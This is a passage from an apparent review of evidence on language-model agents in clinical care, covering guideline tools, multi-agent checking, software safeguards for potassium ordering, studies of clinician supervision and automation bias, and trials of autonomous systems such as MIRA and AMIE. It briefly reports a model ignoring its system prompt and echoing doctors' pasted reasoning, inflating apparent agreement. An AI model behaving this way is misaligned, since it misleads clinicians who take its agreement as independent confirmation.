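| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med, reasoning and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, default reasoning | 37.6 | 41.2 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with retrieved passages | 45.7 | 69.9 | 90.5 |
| VerClin | 50.4 | 74.4 | 90.5 |

Most of the gain on HealthBench Professional came from simply having the guideline text. The text probably helped so much partly because the researchers derived it from the benchmarks' own guidelines and grading criteria. They also corrected VerClin's rules using its failures on the same benchmarks they later scored it on. Without those corrections, its score on HealthBench Professional fell to 69.5, about the same as simple retrieval. Formal rules have therefore not been shown to work better than retrieved text in a hospital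 whose cases weren't used to tune the system.

VerClin also doesn't check that its answers follow the guidelines. Its program determines which guidelines apply, and GPT-5.2 then writes the answer. On HealthBench Hard, instruction following was the only category in which VerClin did worse than retrieval.

### More agents, more invented claims

Another idea is to have several agents check one another. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) tested this with four models on three tasks: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in summaries. Hallucination here means a false, unsupported or contradictory claim in the model's stated reasoning, not a request for a nonexistent tool. The study compared a single agent with three multi-agent setups: a panel of specialists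 with a moderator, a debate, and a hierarchy in which agents revised one another's answers.

The groups had better task scores than the single agent in 23 of 36 comparisons. Hallucination changed clearly in only 12 of the 36. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, across the other three models. On the exam questions, for example, a panel reduced GPT-5.4-mini's share of hallucinated claims from 15.3% to 13.1%, while a debate raised Llama 3.2 3B's share from 29.7% to 35.1%. Expanding the groups from three agents to seven made almost no difference.

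Replacing the final agent in the Llama hierarchy with GPT-5.4-mini cut the rate of false claims on the exam questions from 14.8% to 4.4%. But GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2%, so a hospital could get the same benefit by using the stronger model without the hierarchy.

Specific feedback worked better than discussion for most models. When shown its flagged claims and the evidence against them, GPT-5.4-mini made 53% fewer false claims on the exam questions. Llama 3.2 3B did not measurably improve. Feedback that identifies the exact error may therefore help only if the model is good enough to use it. The study did not cover omissions or tool use, so it can't show whether a second agent would detect a skipped test.

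### A worked design for replacing potassium

A hospital can combine these remedies for a narrow task. Suppose an agent has to check a patient's potassium and, if it is low, order replacement potassium according to a written protocol. The table groups the possible errors by what software can do about them.

| Error | Software can | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Order for the wrong patient | Block it | Take the patient number from the open chart, so the agent never types it |
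| Wrong drug code or unit | Block it | Offer only the protocol's potassium product, with a fixed unit |
| No potassium check before the order | Block it | Reject the order unless the log contains a recent result for this patient |
| Order despite a normal result, or a dose ten times too high | Block it | Compare the result with the threshold and recalculate the dose |
| Order that exists only in the note | Block it | Keep the task open until the order appears in the record |
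| No order despite a low result | Flag it | Alert a clinician, since there may be a good reason |
| Wrong potassium value in the note | Flag it | Compare the numbers in the note with the record |
| Kidney disease, or another drug that raises potassium | Flag it | Search the test results and medication list |
| Doubtful result, unknown cause, or a patient the protocol doesn't fit | Do little | Leave the decision to a clinician |

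If the agent tries to order potassium without checking the level, the software rejects the order and reports which result is missing. The agent can then retrieve that result and try again, correcting an error that would otherwise have been silent. After two failed repairs, the software should pass the case to a clinician, because a third repair never helped in Shen's test.

Ghafouri's rule-based program caught skipped laboratory checks but not wrong codes, so restricting the codes in advance is safer. When MedGemma was used as a judge, it missed some potentially dangerous overdoses, but recalculating a dose takes only arithmetic.

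An LLM judge can still provide a second check on the written note if it is given the right evidence. Judges that examined each step using only the tool calls flagged 39% of correct runs. This fell to 7% when they were also given the record system's responses. Adding the agent's reasoning lowered their detection rate for misreported values by 18 percentage points, so the judge should not be given it.

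The remaining decisions require clinical judgement. A low potassium result may come from vomiting, a diuretic or a faulty sample, and replacing the potassium does not treat the cause. The patient may also have told a nurse something that is not in the record.

The design works because the protocol specifies a threshold and a dose. Abdominal pain has no equivalent rule at the start, because the required tests depend on a diagnosis that nobody has made yet. Software could require a physical examination and basic blood tests for every patient with abdominal pain, but a clinician or a model would still have to decide which guideline applies.

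## Do supervising clinicians catch the errors?

Supervising clinicians catch some errors but let many through. In the most detailed study from routine care, they fully or partly adopted more than half of a model's harmful recommendations. In experiments, doctors usually do better with a model's advice than without it, but worse when the advice is wrong. The 2024 argument for supervision assumed that clinicians would make up for the models' weaknesses, an assumption that later evidence only partly supports.

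### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can stop an error only if they notice it, have the information and time to judge it, and can block the action before it takes effect. The software usually rejects a malformed order, but an order placed without a required check looks normal unless the reviewer reads the record of the model's steps. A reviewer who reads that record after a nurse has given the drug can only limit the harm.

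Sivanathan and colleagues cite a benchmark of 4,249 management decisions in which 76.6% of the errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. An incomplete plan can also lead the reviewer to omit something. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A doctor who would normally have ordered a pancreatic enzyme test may not think of it when a tidy plan is on the screen. People also defer more to outputs that are harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

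### Harmful advice in sixteen Kenyan clinics

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. Between July and September 2024, staff could press a button that sent the patient's notes to GPT-4o and returned advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment, which they were free to ignore. A panel of Kenyan physicians later reviewed the records of 1,469 consultations, so the study was retrospective, although Sivanathan and colleagues call it prospective.

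The panel found a harmful recommendation in 115 consultations, or 7.8%. The clinician fully adopted the advice in 25 of them, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48. The adoption rate was therefore 67 out of 115, or 58%. (The figure of 59% that Sivanathan and colleagues give comes from adding two rounded percentages.) Multiplying the two rates gives the share of consultations in which harmful advice got past the clinician:

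7.8% × 58% = 4.6%

That is between four and five in every hundred patients. Follow-up reviews found that none of them came to harm as a result, and the panel had rated 78 of the 115 recommendations as minor concerns. But with only 67 patients, finding no harm is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, by the rule of three.

The 58% probably overstates how often the model misled a clinician. The researchers re-examined the 37 cases rated as major concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. In such a case, "adopting" the advice only means keeping the original plan, and the model has failed to catch an error rather than introduced one.

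The same problem affects the study's most striking comparison, from which Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice. The clinicians' own notes contained a safety concern in 547 consultations, and the model's advice helped to remove the risk, at least partly, in 118 of them (22%). But clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all consultations. A clinician who leaves the notes unchanged is counted as ignoring the advice if it was good and as adopting it if it was harmful, so inertia could explain part of the gap. Clinicians adopted the model's harmful advice in 67 consultations, fewer than the 118 in which its advice helped.

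### When the software checks the clinician

Penda Health later changed the tool to run automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. Two further studies tested this version, and the figures above don't include their results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which Penda staff helped write, covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

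The other study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and included 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Clinicians with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

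In both studies, the clinician makes the plan and the software looks for mistakes in it, which is the reverse of supervising a model. This arrangement also depends on how clinicians respond, and a hospital can't assume that a correct warning will lead to a correction. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 716. Since only 82 alerts had neutral or unsafe advice, at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to safe and appropriate advice.

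### Medication reviews in the NHS

A reviewer who checks whether a model has found the right problem may still miss a bad solution. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the coded health records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, chosen to cover a wide range of complexity and risk. The model looked for medication problems and proposed solutions, and an experienced clinician graded its output for 277 patients.

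The researchers scored the model at three levels. At the first, it flagged all 206 patients who needed a change, a sensitivity of 100%, but also flagged 12 of the 71 who did not. At the second, it identified every issue correctly in 121 of the 206. At the third, it proposed a fully correct intervention for 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly left unflagged, its output was entirely correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

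The team sorted 178 failures into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was uncertain | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without first asking the specialist |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting four kinds of heart medicine in a frail 80-year-old woman |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two ramipril tablets that add up to the intended dose as a duplicate |
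| Factual errors | 25 | Stating that a heart drug contained clopidogrel |
| Process blindness | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of gradually |

Process blindness means pursuing the right goal in an unsafe way. For one woman with severe obesity, the model correctly identified her contraceptive pill as unsuitable but recommended stopping it before discussing an alternative. A reviewer who agreed that the pill was unsuitable could easily approve the whole plan.

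A reviewer can settle only the factual errors, 14% of the total, with a reference book. Judging the others requires knowledge of the patient or of local practice. Some may come from the study's set-up, because the prompt required specific actions, the records contained no free-text notes, and the model could not ask for more information. The researchers estimate that if nobody had reviewed the recommendations, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm.

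The evaluation also tested supervision by accident. The clinician saw the model's output while judging each patient, and in 95.7% of cases agreed with it on whether the patient needed a change. Normand and colleagues then ran the model ten more times on each patient. If the clinician's judgement had been independent, new runs should have agreed with it about as often as the original did. The researchers used the variation between runs to estimate that new runs would agree with it only 87.8% of the time. They attribute the 7.9-point difference to anchoring, meaning that seeing the output pulled the clinician's judgement towards it. The perfect sensitivity is therefore doubtful too, since the clinician may have overlooked problems the model had not mentioned.

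### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias in medicine by giving doctors advice that the researchers know to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

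Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 18.3 percentage points less often. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the model was optional and that about 70% of the participants did so. If reasoning scores on the three unaltered cases were unaffected, scores on the cases with flawed recommendations fell by about 28 points.

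The comparison group received correct advice, so this loss combines the harm of being misled (automation bias) with the lack of useful help. A third group without AI would have separated the two.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 voice consultations that thirteen Spanish family doctors conducted with simulated patients. An assistant generated possible diagnoses during each consultation, but the doctor could see them in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and in 38.8% if they couldn't. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The 38.8% figure shows that doctors and models often make the same mistakes independently, so a doctor's agreement with a wrong output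 doesn't prove that the output caused the error. It also means that supervisors are least likely to catch a model's errors in cases that would have misled them anyway.

The assistant helped overall. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations when the doctor could see the assistant's suggestions, and in 62.3% when the doctor could not. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

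Experienced clinicians catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment shows that trust can badly mislead even specialists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because the suggestions did not come from a language model and 12 of the last 40 were wrong.

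Some evidence from routine care is less alarming. The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether software could distinguish notes that doctors wrote with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. The software did hardly better than chance. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. But the result would be the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the test did not measure how many errors they caught.

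### Recording one's own judgement first

An obvious remedy is to have clinicians answer each question before they see the model's answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians answered each question alone, saw the answer from a system that cites its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

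In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these, so recording a correct judgement first did not reliably protect them. When they thought that none of the cited sources supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but when they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so some of the gap may come from questions whose answers were less clear. Still, a citation is evidently not a safeguard unless the reader checks whether it supports the claim for this patient.

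*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 70 American doctors did better when they saw the model's analysis before or after giving their own answers. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis, which was not significantly different from 85%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the analysis first did 8.9 points better. Answering first therefore has no proven advantage for average performance. It might still help when the model is wrong, but neither study planted errors to test this.

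Having doctors answer first also created a new problem, because they then pasted their answers into the model. The system prompt told the model to complete its own analysis before considering those answers, but it appears not to have done so. Lopez and colleagues later ran GPT-4o on data from the same trial. At least three of the model's possible diagnoses matched the doctor's in 8.3% of runs when it saw only the case, and in 79.4% when it also saw the doctor's reasoning. A doctor may take this agreement as confirmation when the model is largely repeating what the doctor wrote. The simplest solution is for the software to withhold the doctor's answer until the model has given its own.

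Warning clinicians about doubtful outputs has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial tested both cues together, so their separate effects are unknown. Explanations are less dependable. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of earlier trials, cites an experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations.

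### Does the reviewer improve on the model?

Most of these studies compare doctors who have a model with doctors who do not. For assessing supervision, it is more relevant to compare a supervised model with the same model alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model alone scored 87%, slightly but not significantly higher than either group of doctors using it. The data from Chanda and colleagues allow a similar comparison. Their system was right on 168 (87.5%) of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, while the physicians' final answers were right 82.6% of the time across the whole study.

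On average, the doctors' review did not raise accuracy above the model's own level in either study. But both studies used written questions or cases that gave the doctor and the model the same information. At the bedside, a clinician may know that the patient has stopped taking a tablet, or see that they look much worse than their results suggest. That knowledge would have prevented many of the NHS failures, but these studies could not measure its effect.

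### The time that checking takes

Clinicians supervising a model have so far saved little time in these studies. Consultations in the Spanish simulation took 10.7% longer with the assistant. *AI Consilium* summarises an earlier trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient care tasks but needed more time. In the Kenyan randomised trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool. Running the model in that trial cost about four US cents per patient, so the clinician's time is likely to be the larger expense.

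A simple calculation shows when checking a draft is worthwhile. Let *w* be the time a clinician needs to do the task alone, *r* the time to check the model's draft, and *k* the share of drafts that need no changes. If the clinician redoes every faulty draft from the beginning, the average time is *r* + (1 − *k*) × *w*. This is less than *w* only if

*r* < *k* × *w*

In the NHS evaluation, *k* was 46.9%, so if a medication review takes 20 minutes, the check would have to take less than about nine. The real limit is higher, because many of the faulty drafts were partly right and quicker to correct than to replace. But a proper check includes reading the patient's record, which is much of the original work. A reviewer under pressure can save time by reading only the draft, but will then miss errors that are visible only in the record. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment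 without a language model, time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

### Every case, a sample or an alert

A hospital can have clinicians review every output, a random sample, or only those that software flags. The number of harmful outputs that survive is

*N* × *h* × (1 − *s* × *c*)

where *N* is the number of cases, *h* the share with a harmful output, *s* the share of harmful outputs that reach a reviewer, and *c* the share of those that the reviewer stops. In the sixteen-clinic study, *h* was 7.8%, *s* was 1 and *c* was 42%, which gives the 4.6 per 100 calculated above. A low rate of surviving errors can also come mainly from a good model. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which did not test a language model, pathologists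 adopted a harmful error in only 0.2% of 5,264 observations. The software was wrong in just 120 of them, so they still adopted about one in ten of its errors.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 cases, using the Kenyan rate of harmful outputs. The other assumptions are only illustrative: a review takes three minutes, the sample covers a tenth of the cases, and the alert flags 80% of harmful outputs and 10% of the others.

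| Form of review | Cases reviewed | Time | Harmful outputs left if reviewers stop 42% | If they stop 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 1,000 | 50 hours | 45 | 16 |
| Random tenth | 100 | 5 hours | 75 | 72 |
| On alert | 155 | 8 hours | 52 | 28 |

Sampling protects hardly any individual patients. It is useful for estimating how often the model fails, and reviewers doing this can take their time and work without seeing the model's answer first. Reviewing only the outputs that trigger an alert comes close to the protection of reviewing everything, with about a sixth of the work. It would be safer than full review if reviewers used the time saved to look carefully enough. If the alert finds 80% of harmful outputs, they would have to stop at least 53% of the harmful outputs they see to do better than reviewers who check everything and stop 42%. The responses to the red alerts in Kenya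 are a reason not to assume they would.

When clinicians review only the cases an alert flags, nobody sees the errors it misses. These may well be omissions, which both software and LLM judges are worst at detecting. A hospital can estimate how often the alert misses errors by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases. It can also keep full review where an error would do the most harm. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* rated 3.1% of DeepSeek's ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning as potentially very harmful, compared with 2% of ChatGPT's and 0.8% of physicians'. It recommends that a senior physician review every LLM-written record, with stricter checks for critically ill patients. In the NHS evaluation, the model's average score fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more, so hospitals could also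 use the number of medicines to decide which outputs need the closest review.

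## Does the evidence support letting a model act without a clinician?

The evidence currently supports letting a model act without a clinician for a few narrow tasks at most. In simulations, agents have diagnosed emergency patients more accurately than board-certified doctors and followed guidelines more closely. But researchers have mostly tested them on patients with one clear problem, often using histories that clinicians had already written. When Google tried its system on real patients, a physician watched every conversation. Utah has authorised an AI agent to renew prescriptions on its own, but doctors were still checking every renewal in July 2026.

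### The argument in five premises

The case against autonomous use that grew out of the 2024 hospital study runs as follows:

1. Clinical tasks depend on explicit instructions, such as which checks must come before an order.
2. Models break these instructions at some rate.
3. Software does not catch all of the breaks.
4. The breaks that get through cause more harm than is acceptable.
5. A clinician who reviewed each case would reduce that harm.

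If all five are true, a model should not act until a clinician has reviewed the case.

Nothing published since 2024 challenges the claim that clinical work depends on instructions. The larger current models make format errors far less often than earlier models did, but they still skip steps. Software can block most failures to follow instructions when an agent replaces potassium under a written protocol, but nobody can write equivalent rules for a patient who arrives with abdominal pain.

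The claim that clinicians reduce a model's harmful advice now has weaker support. In the Kenyan clinics, they stopped fewer than half of the model's harmful recommendations, and in two experiments, doctors who reviewed a model's answers did no better than the model alone. The claim still holds because clinicians stopped some of the harmful advice, but it does not follow that supervision makes an unsafe model safe.

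The argument therefore depends mainly on how much harm is acceptable compared with the alternatives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that errors harm five patients in 100 when doctors work alone, four when a model works alone, and three when a doctor reviews the model's work. The model alone would then be better than current care but worse than supervised care. Where no doctor is available, the fair comparison would be with no care.

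The 2024 study did not include a fair comparison of how often models and doctors skip required steps. Unless a hospital knows how often clinicians skip them, it can't tell whether a model's omissions are unusual.

### Whole emergency cases in a simulated hospital

The strongest evidence for autonomy comes from *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Kather, 2026), published in *Nature* in June 2026. It presents MIRA, an agent that handles an emergency case from the first question to admission. MIRA ran in a simulated record system with no connection to real patients. A second language model played the patient and answered from the documented history. MIRA had eleven tools for tasks such as examining the patient, ordering tests and scans, prescribing drugs and requesting operations. The catalogue of procedures alone had 85,257 entries.

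The 574 cases came from MIMIC-IV, the Boston records that Hager and colleagues had used. They covered the same four abdominal diseases plus pneumonia, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), urinary tract infection and pancreatic cancer. Four board-certified physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same tools and simulated patient. The table combines figures from the supplement with figures from *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, a review of the study by the cardiologist Eric Topol.

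| Measure | MIRA | Board-certified physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Guideline recommendations met, average per patient | 81% | 46% |
| Blood tests from the original record that they also ordered | 51% | 28% |
| Procedures from the original record that they also ordered | 53.5% | 38.3% |
| Duplicate drug entries | 4.6% | 6.8% |

In 48 cases only MIRA had the right diagnosis, and in 18 only the physicians did. MIRA used GPT-4o, which was already old when the study appeared, so a current model would probably do better.

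MIRA met 403 of 495 individual guideline recommendations, and the physicians met 246. Painkillers account for 99 of the 157 recommendations by which MIRA led. Without them, MIRA still had a clear lead, meeting 79% of the recommendations compared with the physicians' 60%. The physicians did better on antibiotics for cholecystitis, prescribing suitably for 82% of patients compared with MIRA's 71%, although with 34 patients the difference could be chance.

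MIRA also left out steps. It ordered fewer unnecessary scans than the physicians but more often missed scans that the patient's original doctors had ordered. For ten patients with pancreatitis, the physicians matched the original imaging and MIRA did not. There were no pancreatitis patients for whom MIRA matched it and the physicians did not.

### Drug orders and admissions

According to Topol, 99.8% of 468 medication orders were correct for indication and safety, which includes allergies, interactions and kidney function. In the supplement, a physician checked the individual fields in 468 orders for 56 patients and marked the dose as incorrect in 11 orders and the route (by mouth or into a vein, for example) in 15. Some of these entries may have been unclear rather than dangerous. Even so, about one dose was marked incorrect for every five patients, and an autonomous agent would have sent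 those orders on as written.

MIRA correctly gave a patient with a lung clot two overlapping blood thinners, warfarin and enoxaparin, but did not record that the enoxaparin should stop after five to seven days. According to the supplement, the ward team would normally settle this later, on its rounds, but an agent managing the whole stay would have to do so itself.

The researchers also tested whether MIRA could decide which patients needed hospital admission. They created 80 variants of 20 cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, some of them mild enough to treat at home. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission and nine of the 42 who did not, which is the safer kind of mistake. But by the rule of three, zero misses among 38 patients is compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 8%, and the uncertainty is greater still because the variants were not independent.

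The simulated patient's behaviour may have affected MIRA's accuracy. On 80 cases, MIRA's accuracy was 94% with an ordinary patient, 88% when the patient kept mentioning a friend with cancer, and 86% when the patient insisted on being healthy. For cholecystitis, correct diagnoses fell from ten to six when the patient mentioned the friend. Topol writes that changes in the patient's behaviour did not affect performance, and none of the declines was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But with only 80 cases, the study could easily have missed a real decline of this size.

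### What the referees objected to

*Nature* published the referees' reports alongside Kather's paper. The first round covered an earlier version, which compared the agent with four residents and two specialists. The referees considered that group too junior and too small to represent "human physicians". They also objected that language models from the same family as the agent had scored its work, and that every patient in the test had been ill enough to be admitted. Another objection was that doctors got no credit for writing "continue home medication", while the agent had instructions to list each drug.

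The researchers answered many of these points. They added the four board-certified physicians, created the cases that did not need admission, and gave doctors credit for the shorthand. They also had a physician check the automatic guideline scores, and the physician and the automatic scoring agreed on 242 of 256 judgements.

Other objections concern the design and still apply. Each patient had one of eight known diagnoses, and the researchers had removed ambiguous cases, which are common in real emergency departments. If MIRA or a physician asked for a test that the original doctors had not done, the system returned no result. One referee argued that the task suited software better than people, since doctors do much of their work outside the record system.

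Outside experts raised further doubts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026). Midhun Parakkal Unni of the University of Sheffield suggested that GPT-4o may have been trained on papers that used the same patient database. His colleague Wei Xing pointed out that MIRA ordered about twice as many blood tests as the physicians, and that the extra information could explain its accuracy. That is plausible, but ordering useful tests is part of the job, and the physicians could have ordered them too.

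Xing also argued that MIRA's lead came mostly from diseases with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis, and was smallest for pneumonia and urinary tract infection. The supplement's counts contradict the claim about pneumonia and urinary tract infection. MIRA's net gain over the board-certified physicians was five of 26 patients with pneumonia, seven of 45 with urinary tract infection and seven of 42 with pancreatitis, compared with one of 45 with pulmonary embolism. The groups are too small to rank the diseases confidently.

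In TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), Kather compares AI agents like MIRA to an aircraft's autopilot and says that ultimate responsibility "will always remain with the physicians".

### How often doctors leave out steps

MIRA's comparison group provides the closest substitute for the missing figure. Board-certified physicians working under the same conditions as the agent met fewer than half of the guideline recommendations for the average patient. If they met as few on a ward, skipped steps would be a stronger argument against doctors than against MIRA.

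The result almost certainly overstates how often physicians leave things out on a ward. These physicians were typing orders for a simulated patient who was not in real pain, which may be why painkillers were the largest gap. In a real department, nurses, pharmacists and the admitting team fill in much of what the first doctor leaves out. The most extreme result was that MIRA documented 95% of the drugs patients were taking at home, while the board-certified physicians documented 12.5%. In the supplement, Kather attributes this gap to how emergency doctors divide their work and set priorities.

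But omissions are common in real hospitals. The supplement cites a prospective study in which 53.6% of patients had at least one unintended discrepancy in their medication at admission. In the Kenyan clinics, reviewers found safety concerns in the clinicians' own notes nearly five times as often as they found harmful recommendations from the model. Reviewers may have judged the two by different standards, but these figures are no reason to assume that clinicians working alone make fewer errors than a model.

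No study has followed real patients whose care depended on a model's orders alone, so it is unproven whether the model's errors would cause unacceptable harm. A model that omits fewer steps than one doctor could still do worse than a team whose members correct each other.

### Google's system with actors and with patients

AMIE, a conversational system from Google, interviews patients by text and proposes diagnoses and treatment plans. In a second *Nature* study from June 2026, researchers compared it with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios, each with three visits by a patient actor. Specialist raters found AMIE's management reasoning at least as good as the physicians' overall. Topol reports that by the third visit, AMIE's management plans scored 98% and the physicians' scored 81%. AMIE's treatments were precise in 95% of cases, compared with 67% for the physicians, he reports.

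Precision here partly means writing down more detail. In one scenario, a physician wrote that the patient should have an antibiotic, while AMIE named amoxicillin, gave the dose and duration, and added a check for penicillin allergy. A physician would supply those details when writing the prescription, but an agent has to include them because nobody else will. Topol also warns that following guidelines closely is not always good for a patient whose needs or fears they don't address.

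AMIE has also talked to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), it took histories from 100 adults up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A physician followed each conversation on a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the system might cause harm, or if the patient asked. No physician had to stop a conversation.

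The supervising physicians intervened in three cases. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. The first two interventions concerned the information that could matter most to a patient with no doctor present. The first patient turned out not to have the emergency, so the question prevented no harm, but nobody would have asked it without a supervisor.

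For the 98 patients who attended their appointment or a telehealth visit, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis eight weeks later. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases, among the first three in 75%, and at the top in 56%. A clinician can use a list of seven possibilities, but an agent acting alone usually has to commit to one or two. For 52 of the patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and the physician who made it had received AMIE's list beforehand, so some of the agreement could reflect AMIE's influence.

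Evaluators who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its plans about the same as the physicians'. The physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. AMIE was at a disadvantage because it could not examine anyone, while the physicians could see the patient and read AMIE's notes.

### Agreement with clinicians in primary care

A study by Saenz and colleagues comes closest to testing autonomous primary care on real consultations. According to a summary by Sivanathan and colleagues, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 telemedicine encounters, counting only those in which the system's confidence exceeded a threshold set in advance. Agreement was 87.0% in the excluded encounters.

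Sivanathan and colleagues treat the threshold as a way to remove difficult patients from the evaluation. It can also be a safety feature, provided the system uses the same threshold in practice and passes every patient below it to a doctor. Its safety value then depends on how well it separates good diagnoses from bad ones. It held back 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true condition and let about 18% through.

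The study included only consultations about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis, and the threshold cannot correct for the exclusion of patients with several vague complaints. Agreement with a clinician is also an imperfect measure, because the clinician may be wrong.

According to UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality*, researchers compared an AI program's recommendations with physicians' final decisions in 461 urgent care visits at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The two matched in 56.8% of visits. When they differed, reviewers rated the program higher 64% of the time and the physician higher 36% of the time. The physician's decision was therefore rated lower in about 28% of all visits, and the program's recommendation in about 16%.

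The program did better on average, but the physicians did better when symptoms changed over time or the patient needed an examination. A clinic could try to identify these patients at the start and send them to a physician. However, the study was retrospective and does not establish what would have happened to patients if the program had acted alone.

### The patients these studies left out

Sivanathan and colleagues argue that evaluations repeatedly exclude the patients who would show that a system is dangerous. AMIE's patients in Boston had a single main complaint, spoke English and used a computer, and triage staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. MIRA's simulated patients answered from histories that clinicians had taken and written up, so they could not report symptoms that the clinicians had not recorded. Real patients also often don't know which details matter.

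MIRA still had to ask for the information. An audit of 933 conversations, including those with physicians, found that the simulated patient never revealed the diagnosis prematurely. But because the simulated patient answers from a finished history, the interview is partly an exercise in retrieving information, a complaint one of the referees also made.

Real-world evidence is also scarce for language models in health care generally. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations, only 5% of which used data from real patient care. A later review of 4,609 studies found 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

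If a study shows that a system works for adults with one minor complaint, a clinic could reasonably use it for those patients. But the clinic would need a reliable way to identify them, and this screening is itself a clinical task. In Boston, clinic staff did the screening, and two of the 114 patients who began a conversation with AMIE still had a concern that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. Staff missed them because the reason recorded for each appointment was not what the patient wanted to discuss.

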